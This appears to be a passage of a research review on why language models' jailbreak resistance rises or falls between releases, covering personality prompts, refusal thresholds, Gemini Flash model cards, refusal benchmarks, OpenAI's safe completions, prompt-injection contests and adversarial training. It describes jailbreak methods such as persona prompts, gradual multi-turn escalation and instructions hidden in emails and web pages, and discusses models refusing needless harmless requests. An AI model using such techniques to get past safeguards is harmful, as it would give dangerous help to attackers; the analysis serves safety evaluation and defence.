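Warm models in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm wrong beliefs. That warmth also makes a model easier to persuade into giving dangerous help is a guess, because accepting a false fact is a different failure, and safety training works directly against only giving dangerous help. Anthropic's model also changed in unknown ways between the two releases, so its weakness to persuasion can't be attributed to a warmer or more agreeable character. Ibrahim and colleagues could test the link directly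 by running the same persuasion attacks on the warm, cold and original versions of one model, which they already have.

Research on personality prompts is more closely related to jailbreaks. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared three kinds of jailbreak against each of seven older open models in its default state. They then replayed the jailbreaks after adding a system prompt that gave the model one of five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism. One attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58% when the prompt made the model conscientious. Another attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2% under one of the five traits.

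Agreeable personalities were not consistently more vulnerable to attack. Even on a single model, the same trait could make one attack more successful and another less so. On Llama 2 7B, conscientiousness raised the success of one attack by 56 points, a second by 4, and a third not at all. This counts against a simple rule that friendlier models are easier to jailbreak, at least when the friendliness comes from a prompt and not from training.

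Park and colleagues also report that in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality was more vulnerable than the default. Chance alone could produce a similar count. If the prompts had only shuffled the six success rates at random, one of the five personalities would have had the highest rate in five cases out of six, or 17.5 of the 21. A shift from 2% to 58% is much harder to explain by chance, especially since the attacker had prepared the jailbreaks for the default state.

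Their most useful result for developers is that, without a jailbreak, harmful requests succeeded 0% of the time under every personality, including those under which jailbreaks worked far better. The warm and original models' similar refusal rates on AdvBench could therefore hide a difference in how well they resist jailbreaks. Prompts that ordinary users share to give models a role had effects comparable to those of the personalities. In one set of 15, they changed an attack success rate of 14% by between −10 and +50 percentage points.

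Training a malicious character into a model can weaken its resistance to adversarial prompts. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on such characters gave in to jailbreaks that matched the character far more often than the original models did. No developer would train a chatbot that way on purpose, and the result doesn't carry over to training a model to be warm.

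*The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests how even a benign character might make a model easier to jailbreak. The researchers measured how far a model's internal activity was from that of its default assistant persona. In one case study, a jailbreak told a Qwen model to play a broker who arranges insider trading, and the model gave unethical advice as its activity moved away from the assistant persona. Ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought the activity back, after which the model refused the next harmful question in half of the runs. When the researchers limited how far the activity could move, the harmful answers stopped entirely. If training for warmth or companionship moved a model's usual activity away from the assistant persona, a jailbreak would not have to move it as far. The case study didn't test this, because it started from the default persona and used an openly criminal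 role.

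## How cutting needless refusals can let harmful requests through

Developers sometimes make a new model refuse less often because needless refusals annoy users and make the product less useful. Unless the new model is also better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, it will answer some harmful requests that its predecessor refused.

### Refusal as a threshold

Suppose a model scores each request for how harmful it looks and refuses those that score above a threshold. Zhang and colleagues measured something like this in open models, where a prompt's position along one direction of internal activity largely predicted whether the model would refuse.

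Let the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of harmful requests a bell curve centred on d. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The two error rates are then

needless refusals = 1 − Φ(t)

harmful requests answered = Φ(t − d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The distance d between the curves measures discrimination. An adversarial prompt that makes a harmful request look less harmful by 1 changes the second formula to Φ(t − d + 1).

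| | Needless refusals | Harmful requests answered | Harmful requests answered, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model (d = 3, t = 1.355) | 8.8% | 5.0% | 26% |
| Higher threshold (d = 3, t = 2.0) | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50% |
| Higher threshold and better discrimination (d = 4, t = 2.0) | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% |

Raising the threshold removes about three quarters of the needless refusals but triples the number of harmful answers. The same attack now works on half of all harmful requests instead of a quarter. With the curves 4 apart, the model refuses just as few harmless requests and makes fewer errors of both kinds than the old model.

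The higher threshold lowers the refusal rate by 11 percentage points for plain harmful requests and by 24 points for those under attack. The attack moves harmful requests' scores closer to the threshold, where a small change in the threshold changes the outcome for many of them. A developer that tests only plain requests will therefore underestimate the drop. The formula also applies to jailbreaks that suppress refusal while the model still detects the harm, because raising the threshold by 1 for a particular prompt has the same effect as lowering its score by 1.

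A developer might still accept the higher threshold, since most requests are harmless. If one request in 100 is harmful, then out of 10,000 requests the change prevents 643 needless refusals and allows 11 more harmful answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a harmful answer is. The threshold with the lowest total cost is

t = d/2 + (1/d) × ln(R)

where R is the number of harmless requests times the cost of a needless refusal, divided by the number of harmful requests times the cost of a harmful answer. In this example, the old threshold of 1.355 is the best choice if one harmful answer is as bad as 153 needless refusals, and 2.0 is the best choice if it is as bad as 22. A threshold that suits crude humour would therefore be far too high for questions about dangerous viruses.

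Anyone who knows both error rates can work backwards to the threshold and the discrimination:

t = −Φ⁻¹(share of harmless requests refused)

d = Φ⁻¹(share of harmful requests refused) + t

These formulas help interpret the experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat to accept images. The last two columns below are calculated from their results on text prompts.

| | Needless refusals | Attack success rate | Threshold t | Discrimination d |
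|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before image training | 68.0% | 10.4% | −0.47 | 0.79 |
| After image training | 19.6% | 54.4% | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| After image training, then safety training | 73.2% | 0.7% | −0.62 | 1.84 |

Image training raised the refusal threshold by 1.3 but barely reduced discrimination, the model's ability to tell attacks from harmless requests. The later safety training more than doubled discrimination but set the threshold so low that the model refused most harmless requests. If the model kept that discrimination but returned to the earlier 19.6% rate of needless refusals, the formula predicts that 16% of attacks would succeed, far below 54.4%.

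These estimates are rough because the harmless and harmful prompts came from different benchmarks and because real scores may not follow two bell curves of equal width.

### Google's Flash models

Google's model cards report how violation rates changed between each Flash model and its predecessor, and the later cards also report changes in needless refusals. The Gemini 2.5 Flash card shows the largest increases in violations. In Google's automated tests, text violations rose by 8.7 points, image violations by 12.9 points, and the score for following instructions safely by 33.5 points.

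The later figures in the table come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) and its 2026 cards, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Model Card*, *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. All figures are changes in percentage points, and a minus sign means fewer errors.

| New model | Predecessor | Text violations | Multilingual violations | Image violations | Needless refusals |
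|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash (Jun 2025) | 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 | Not given |
| 3 Flash (Dec 2025) | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | −10.4 |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite (Mar 2026) | 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18 | −1.84 | −21.7 | −14.41 |
| 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash (Jul 2026) | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash (Aug 2026) | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | +0.84 |
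| 3.8 Flash (Sep 2026) | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +1.1 |

The fall of 10.4 points in the last column almost certainly means that Gemini 3 Flash refused fewer harmless requests. The cards describe this test as measuring a model's ability to respond to borderline prompts, which would imply that a lower score is worse. But the cards from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards label the row "Lower is better", and the Gemini 3.5 Flash card marks its rise of 0.8 as "non-egregious", a label Google uses for losses.

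A higher threshold could plausibly explain the losses in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google wrote that its new models were more willing to engage with prompts that earlier models may have wrongly refused. If Gemini 2.0 Flash had the old model's error rates from the first example, raising the threshold by about 0.55 would increase harmful answers by 8.7 points and cut needless refusals from 8.8% to 2.8%. The model card gives no figure for needless refusals, so outsiders can't check whether they fell.

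The larger rise in violations for images also fits this explanation. Pictures tend to make harmful requests look less harmful, so a higher threshold for refusal lets more of them through. The multilingual result fits less well, because a higher threshold for all requests should have increased violations in other languages by a similar amount, but they rose by only 1.55 points. Either the change mainly affected English or the English and multilingual tests differ in difficulty.

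The same card compares an April preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The preview's violations were 4.1 points higher for text and 9.6 points higher for images, and its instruction-following score was 30.1 points higher. All three increases were larger in the June version. This would be consistent with training the model to follow instructions gradually weakening its refusals, but two versions of one model are little evidence for a trend.

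### Google's explanation

Google reviewed the flagged answers by hand and reported that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives, meaning acceptable answers that the automated test had flagged, or "not egregious". The "not egregious" losses mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work such as historical fiction. Evaluators outside the development team used prompts that the developers had not seen and found safety performance similar to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

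This is good reason to doubt that the model became 8.7 points more dangerous. But Google doesn't say how many losses were false positives and how many were real but mild. False positives can explain the rise only if they were more common for the new model than for the old one, and mild violations still break Google's policy.

The later cards repeat the sentence about false positives and egregious content almost word for word, whatever the results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* applies the "non-egregious" label even to a rise of 0.10 points. The 2025 explanation is more informative than the later ones because it includes details about creative writing. The card for Gemini 3.8 Flash gives only the standard sentence for the model's multilingual loss, without identifying the languages or subjects involved.

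### Releases that reduced both errors

Gemini 3 Flash broke policy less often than its predecessor and also refused fewer harmless requests. If the two tests are reliable, it must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because changing only how readily a model refuses can't reduce both errors. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved even more. Its violations on images fell by 21.7 points and its needless refusals by 14.41 points.

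Text violations and needless refusals moved in opposite directions in three of the six comparisons that report needless refusals, and in the same direction in the other three. Most of these changes are small enough to be noise. The only two large reductions in needless refusals both came with fewer text violations, so a developer can cut needless refusals substantially without giving up safety.

In Gemini 3.8 Flash, violations in languages other than English rose by 5.4 points. A higher threshold for refusing in all languages would have reduced needless refusals, but these rose by 1.1 points, and violations on the main text test fell slightly. The cause is more likely specific to the other languages, such as safety training that covered them poorly or later training that weakened the model's refusals in them. A higher threshold in those languages alone is also possible if the test of needless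 refusals is mostly in English, which the model card doesn't specify.

Readers can't add these changes together to follow safety across the series, because Google changes its tests between cards and warns that the results aren't directly comparable. The text column from 2.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash, leaving out Flash-Lite, sums to +1.12, but this doesn't show that Gemini 3.8 Flash is about a point less safe than Gemini 2.0 Flash. A three-point gain on a new test may come from entirely different prompts and doesn't cancel an earlier three-point loss.

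Neither the Gemini 2.5 Flash result nor any of these comparisons measures jailbreak resistance. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers jailbreaks in a separate chapter on adversarial robustness, divided into cybersecurity and chemical and biological harm. That chapter uses a different measure from the violation rates in the Flash cards, so Gemini 4 can't simply be added as the next row of the table.

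### Benchmarks that count both errors

Independent benchmarks can show whether a model is safe because it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones or because it refuses a lot. XSTest uses 450 prompts to test this. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, the benchmark pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, with similar prompts that are unsafe.

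The page lists results for 81 models and marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. A saturated test can hide a change in threshold. If a model scores the harmless and harmful prompts 5 apart, raising its threshold from 2.0 to 2.645 increases harmful answers only from 0.1% to 0.9%. In the first example, the same increase in threshold raised them from 5% to 15.9%. The new model would look almost as safe as the old one on XSTest but answer many more harmful requests when the harm is less obvious.

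OR-Bench is a larger benchmark, with about 80,000 prompts. It includes sensitive but harmless prompts that models tend to refuse and toxic prompts that they should refuse, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page. The results on that page cover 26 models and use 150 prompts from each set. With 150 prompts, two models with error rates near 10% need to differ by about 7 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and many changes between releases are smaller than that.

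If models differed only in their thresholds for refusing, those that refused more of the toxic prompts would always refuse more of the harmless ones too. Some models do seem safe largely because they refuse readily. Panfilov and colleagues suspected that Llama 2 resisted attacks unusually well because it refused too much, and OpenAI gave a similar warning about GPT-6 Luna. A model that refuses more of the toxic prompts than another model, but fewer of the harmless ones, is better at telling toxic prompts from harmless ones.

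The results on the OR-Bench page come from a program that looks for typical refusal phrases. If a model responds to a toxic prompt with harmless general information and no refusal phrase, the program counts the answer as unsafe. Training a model to give such answers could therefore make it appear less safe than it is.

Scale AI built FORTRESS partly because tests for jailbreaks are often separate from tests for needless refusals. FORTRESS combines adversarial prompts about national security and public safety with 500 harmless ones. When a provider's filter blocks a prompt before the model can answer, Scale Labs gives an adversarial prompt a harm score of 0 but doesn't count a harmless one as a needless refusal.

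This rule favours strict filters. If a developer added a filter that blocked half of the adversarial prompts and a tenth of the harmless ones, the harm score would fall by about half and the score for needless refusals would not rise. The new release would seem better at distinguishing adversarial prompts from harmless ones, even though a tenth of the harmless prompts would get no answer.

On December 1, 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched an index that combines the two errors in one score, a weighted mean of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. Refusing harmful requests counts for more, but a model that refused everything would still not come first. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes five component tests, including versions of FORTRESS and OR-Bench and a new test of common adversarial techniques.

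A single score can't show whether a model's threshold for refusing has moved. Suppose the score is a weighted average in which refusing harmful requests counts for 70% and answering harmless ones counts for 30%. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 87. A successor that refuses 84% and answers 94% also scores 87, although it answers 16% of harmful requests instead of 10%, an increase of 60%. Comparing two releases requires both rates as well as the combined score.

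The Artificial Analysis index also tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without safety classifiers. These are the conditions an attacker would face, but a better filter alone may raise a closed model's score. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement. It would therefore probably miss a change like the one in Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the real losses were mostly in creative writing.

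### Safe completions

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method it calls safe completions to try to avoid the choice between refusing and complying. The reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety. Yuan and colleagues also describe a change in the rules that the model learns.

Under OpenAI's older policy on illicit behaviour, a model refused any prompt that asked for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or that looked too much like one that did. Under the new policy, the test is whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". The policy forbids detailed procedures and troubleshooting but allows general information. A user who asks how car thieves work, for example, can get a broad overview of well-known methods. If the user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

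With safe completions, the model learns to answer harmless requests in full, give general guidance on restricted subjects, and decline when it can't safely help even in part, explaining why and offering a safer alternative. A model with a single threshold either answers a borderline request in full or refuses it entirely, so if it misjudges a harmful one, it can reveal every detail. With safe completions, the same mistake may reveal only some general information.

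A model that judges its own answer instead of the request should also resist some jailbreaks better. A jailbreak usually changes how the request looks, but dangerous instructions are equally dangerous whatever question produced them. An attack could still work if it also disguises the answer or divides it into harmless-looking parts.

The controlled experiment described earlier compared refusal training with safe completions. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers per prompt. Safe completions matched or improved overall safety and raised the average helpfulness of safe answers to openly malicious prompts by more than one point on a four-point scale.

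Despite that overall result, the model with safe completions gave unsafe answers slightly more often on malicious prompts about illicit activity. One would expect this from a model that sometimes partially answers requests it would previously have refused. Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures are probably less severe.

Their measurements of severity support this. Unsafe answers from the model with safe completions were less likely to be moderately or highly harmful than those from the refusal-trained model. The pattern was the same when they compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, its refusal-trained predecessor, on 620 prompts related to biological risks. There, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were at least moderately harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

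The share of unsafe answers that are severe can fall just because a model gives more mild ones. If 4 of 10 unsafe answers are severe, adding 10 mild ones cuts the severe share from 40% to 20% without preventing any harm. On the biology prompts, GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so its severe share didn't fall just because it gave more mild ones.

Three to five human reviewers compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's new policy. They provided an independent check, since a grader that applies the policy may favour a model trained to follow it.

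| | Answers rated safe | More helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers rated the remaining helpfulness comparisons as ties. Safe completions also cut the share of answers in the lowest safety category by a third in the controlled experiment. The difference between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking was larger, but those models also differ in architecture, training data and ability, so the controlled experiment is better evidence for the method itself.

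### Doubts about safe completions

The experiments used prompts from ordinary ChatGPT traffic instead of jailbreaks. They show that safe completions can make a model more helpful without making it less safe in everyday use, but they don't measure how well it resists a determined attacker.

A general overview may give an attacker more to build on than a refusal would. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks often begin with a plausible purpose and then move from general discussion to practical details. Safe-completion training penalises dangerous details, which should stop the conversation before it reaches them, but the experiments didn't test this.

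*ALTSTEER* (2026), a more cautious method, starts from the same premise that refusals can be shallow and brittle. It aims to have the model refuse the same requests as before, but with explanations and constructive alternatives added. In principle, this could make refusals more useful without leading the model to answer more of attackers' requests.

Reports of jailbreaks appeared within a day of GPT-5's release in August 2025. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* describes attacks by the security companies NeuralTrust and Tenable, which obtained instructions for making an incendiary weapon in three and four messages. Both companies started with a harmless-looking subject and escalated gradually. Partial answers might encourage this kind of escalation, though it also works on models that don't give them.

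SplxAI ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios on GPT-5. The model scored 13.6% on safety without a safety-related system prompt and 57.1% with a basic one. As with GPT-4.1, the score depended heavily on the system prompt.

These reports show that GPT-5 was vulnerable, but not that it was more vulnerable than the models it replaced. SC Media gives no results for GPT-4o or o3 under the same attacks. It reports, citing OpenAI's system card, that GPT-5 performed about as well as both on StrongReject.

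In the independent comparison by human red-teamers described earlier, attacks with images succeeded more often against GPT-5 than against GPT-4o, while text-only attacks succeeded slightly less often. Replacing outright refusals with partial answers could help explain the increase for images, even if each answer followed OpenAI's policy, but it can't easily explain the decrease for text. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safe completions.

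### A new policy or a weaker model

When a new model answers requests that its predecessor refused, the developer may have decided to allow those answers. The model may also have become worse at enforcing an unchanged policy. Grading both models' answers under both the old and the new policy can distinguish these causes. The violation rates below are invented.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
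| Old model | 5% | 3% |
| New model that only follows looser rules | 12% | 3% |
| New model that has also become less robust | 12% | 9% |

A tester who knows only the old policy would see the same rise, from 5% to 12%, for both new models, but under the new policy, one is as safe as its predecessor and the other breaks the rules three times as often.

OpenAI clearly meant to change its rules on illicit behaviour, since it published its reasons. A benchmark that still counts general information about crime as a violation would exaggerate any loss of safety in GPT-5. The case of Gemini 2.5 Flash is less clear. Google deliberately trained it to refuse less, but apart from false positives, the extra violations broke rules that Google still applied, so the reduction in refusals seems to have gone further than the policy allowed. The increase in sexualised text from GPT-5.2 Instant is the hardest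 to classify, because OpenAI reported noticing the change without saying that it was intentional.

Deliberately reducing a model's refusals can also make jailbreaks easier. Once a model may discuss a subject in general terms, an attacker has to disguise only the request for details. A developer who allows more by raising the refusal threshold for all requests, as in the first example, can unintentionally double an attack's success rate. The developer can check for this by running the same jailbreaks on both models and counting only the answers that the new policy forbids.

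Developers can limit the damage by setting different refusal thresholds for different subjects. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google DeepMind strengthened its safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and separately trained the model to refuse fewer beneficial requests. Text violations fell by 1.35 points, but needless refusals rose by 0.25 points, so the training to reduce refusals produced no measurable gain on Google's test. The model may still have become more useful on requests that the test doesn't include.

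## Why some newer models resist attacks better

When researchers try the same jailbreaks on older and newer models, the newer ones usually give fewer harmful answers. The regressions described so far are exceptions, but they are not rare.

### The same attacks on old and new models

Huang and colleagues wrote 60 harmful questions, disguised each with 11 jailbreak methods, and tested the disguised questions on four Llama and eight GPT models. Attacks succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within each family. An attack counted as successful only if the answer was complete and on topic. Of 330 GPT-4o mini answers that contained no refusal phrase, only 73 met this standard.

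The study's design may exaggerate newer models' advantage. Huang and colleagues prepared the attack prompts with Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o mini, so they may work better on older models than on newer ones. The strict standard also counts a partial answer as a failed attack, which favours models trained to give safe completions. Larger models were sometimes easier to attack than small ones, which failed to follow the more complicated attacks.

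Xu and colleagues tried 13 attacks on ten models, all of them now out of date.

| Model | Year | Average attack success rate | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 59.2% | 95.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 61.9% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 56.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 41.6% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 61.6% | 99.0% |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 16.8% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | 35.1% | 73.0% |
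| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 23.6% | 64.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 23.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2025 | 61.8% | 95.0% |

The average attack success rate falls from 61% for the 2023 models to 44% for the 2024 models and 36% for the 2025 models, but every model still had at least one attack that worked more than 60% of the time. Xu and colleagues ran two more experiments to check whether newer models had seen the public test questions in training, and concluded that this did not explain the gains.

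Qwen3 235B did no better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was two years older. It also did worse on ten of the 13 attacks than Qwen2.5-Max, an earlier model from the same developer. But Qwen2.5-Max is closed, meaning it is available only through its developer's service, and that service may filter requests. Filtering might explain why one attack never worked on Qwen2.5-Max but worked at least 27% of the time on every other model. The three most robust models are also closed, and Xu and colleagues list guardrails among the safety measures of all three, so these models' scores may partly reflect filters too.

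*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests to attack AI models. In one contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to take control of 13 models through instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

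Some of those attacks came from people who had been attacking Gemini 2.5 Pro, which biases the comparison against the older model. But the set includes at most nine attacks per model and scenario, so no more than 369 came from those people. Even if all 369 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none worked on Gemini 3 Pro, removing them would leave attack success rates of about 36% and 19%. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore more resistant to these attacks, although prompt injection is a different problem from getting a model to answer a harmful request.

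A low attack success rate per attempt can still be dangerous when attackers can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the last figure would be about 99%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

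### Effort or capability

In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk on his team's results, Xander Davies argues that robustness comes mainly from companies' effort and investment. He thinks newer models' greater intelligence, which might help them see through attacks, is a minor factor. His team at the UK AI Security Institute looks for jailbreaks in leading models. It measures robustness by the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets harmful answers to many different requests.

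| Comparison | Less robust | More robust |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harms and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The comparison within one model is the best evidence for his view. The model is equally intelligent whatever the subject, so general capability can't easily explain why biological safeguards took 30 times as long to break, but developers have put far more work into them. The comparison over six months is weaker evidence, because the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew. Davies calls the measure rough, and his team has broken every model it has tested.

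He also cites data from a Gray Swan contest in which capability explained under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Dziemian and colleagues report a correlation of −0.31 between models' scores on a difficult science test and attack success. Squaring that gives 0.096, nearly the same figure, so the two results may well come from the same contest and shouldn't count as independent evidence. With only 13 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so the data are compatible with both a strong protective effect of capability and no effect.

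Models with similar capabilities can differ in how well they resist attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. In an earlier contest with 22 models, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), o3-mini and o4-mini differed greatly in robustness despite their similar capabilities. GPT-4.5 is much larger than GPT-4o but was not correspondingly harder to attack.

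Panfilov and colleagues found a much stronger link between capability and resistance, but their attackers were AI models, many of them weaker than their targets. A more intelligent model may resist a weak automated attacker and still fail against an expert. Maple and colleagues also tentatively found that larger models lost less safety under attack. The three models with up to 31 billion parameters lost about 21 percentage points on average. The average across all eight models was 7.57 points, so the five larger ones must have lost almost nothing on average.

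Nobody has directly measured the effort that goes into making each model robust, since companies don't publish what they spend on it. The argument therefore risks being circular, with a model's robustness counted as evidence of effort and then explained by that effort. Some of this work may also succeed only with a capable model, since a model has to understand a policy before it can apply it.

### Gaps between leading models

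In *AI Security Leaderboard*, published by FAR.AI in July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested leading models under the same conditions. They broke known jailbreaks down into 67 techniques and combined these into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by an expert. They tried the attacks on requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

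| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs are based on random search. The $14,000 figure, from FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is an estimated minimum. None of the attacks adapted to the model's replies, so a persistent attacker might do better.

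Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks, so the test can't show whether Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol improved on them. Expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains. A general gain in intelligence should have helped in every domain, so this pattern fits work on biology in particular.

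The biology result is less certain than it looks. In a sample of human-labelled answers, the automated judges missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If they missed a third of the successes for every attack, a biology attack that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 show that the miss rate varied between attacks, but missed successes could still have hidden a working attack on Grok 4.5.

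F5 Labs (2026), part of a company that sells security products, found a similar spread in July. The latest flagship models scored between roughly 38% and 53% on average performance, but their security scores ranged from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3.

A model that refuses every plain request for harmful help can still be vulnerable to simple attacks. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, refused every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Under three simple kinds of attack, it gave harmful answers 98% to 100% of the time and kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. One of the attacks was an unmodified public jailbreak for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. The newer model therefore still had this weakness, but the paper gives no success rates for V3.2, so it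 doesn't show whether resistance got worse.

### Training against attacks

In adversarial training, a developer collects attacks that work on a model, trains the model to refuse them, attacks it again and repeats the process. In an idealised form, the training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest value of

average over harmful requests x of [ max over attacks a in A of L(θ, a(x)) ]

Here a(x) is the request x disguised by attack a, L is the safety loss, and A is the set of attacks used in training. The model learns to withstand the worst attack in A, but it may remain vulnerable to attacks outside A unless what it learns carries over to them.

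Xu and colleagues tested a related method, CircuitBreaker, which fine-tunes a model so that the internal activity behind harmful answers breaks down. On Mistral 7B, it stopped between 23% and 97% of previously successful attacks, depending on the type of attack. Applying those shares to the original success rates lowers the average attack success rate on Mistral from 61.9% to about 17%, the same as o1-mini's. CircuitBreaker added almost no delay and slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks. Training can therefore make a weak model much more robust without making it more intelligent, at least against attackers who don't adapt to the defence.

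Attackers who do adapt are harder to resist. Meta trained SecAlign-70B specifically to resist prompt injection, but contestants in the 2026 Gray Swan contest broke it more often than the Claude and GPT models. They began to succeed more often after several thousand attempts, perhaps because they had found strategies that worked and reused them. Attackers can also use more computation to search for attacks, so *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) treats robustness as a contest in which both sides can add computation.

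A model may also learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. Maple and colleagues warn that this can be mistaken for robustness. A developer can check by putting harmless questions in the same jailbreak formats. If the model refuses those too, it has learned to recognise the format but may not have become better at judging the request.

### Reasoning about policy

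OpenAI trains models to recall and apply its safety policy before they answer. This should help against disguised requests, because the model can work out what the user wants before it starts to answer. It also addresses the weakness of refusals that depend on the first words of an answer.

Xu and colleagues attribute part of the gain in recent models to this kind of training, along with outside red-teaming and layered defences, but they didn't test that explanation. It fits the result for o1-mini, where attacks had the lowest average success rate. But attacks succeeded almost four times as often on Qwen3 235B, which can also reason.

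Testing the same model with and without reasoning better isolates the effect of reasoning. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks on Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with reasoning and 35% without. People had developed some of these attacks against the reasoning version, so the true benefit may be larger. In the 2025 contest, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning made no real difference to o3-mini. Latif and colleagues found that Qwen3 gave more unsafe answers with reasoning on.

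These results suggest that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length. A model trained only on mathematics may use its reasoning to justify answering, as Yong and Bach found, while one trained on safety policy has learned what to check. The gain in GPT-5.2 Thinking fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

A separate monitor can also inspect a model's written reasoning. Timm and colleagues recommend this because signs of a harmful request may appear in the reasoning before they reach the answer.

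### Safety data for new kinds of input

Safety training has to cover every kind of input a new model can handle. When Lee and colleagues mixed safety examples containing pictures into image training, they found that protecting one kind of input can leave another exposed.

Xu and colleagues note another gap in safety datasets, which consist mainly of short, single exchanges rather than long conversations. In their tests, one attack that spreads a request over several turns succeeded 61% of the time on average, and 53% even on o1-mini.

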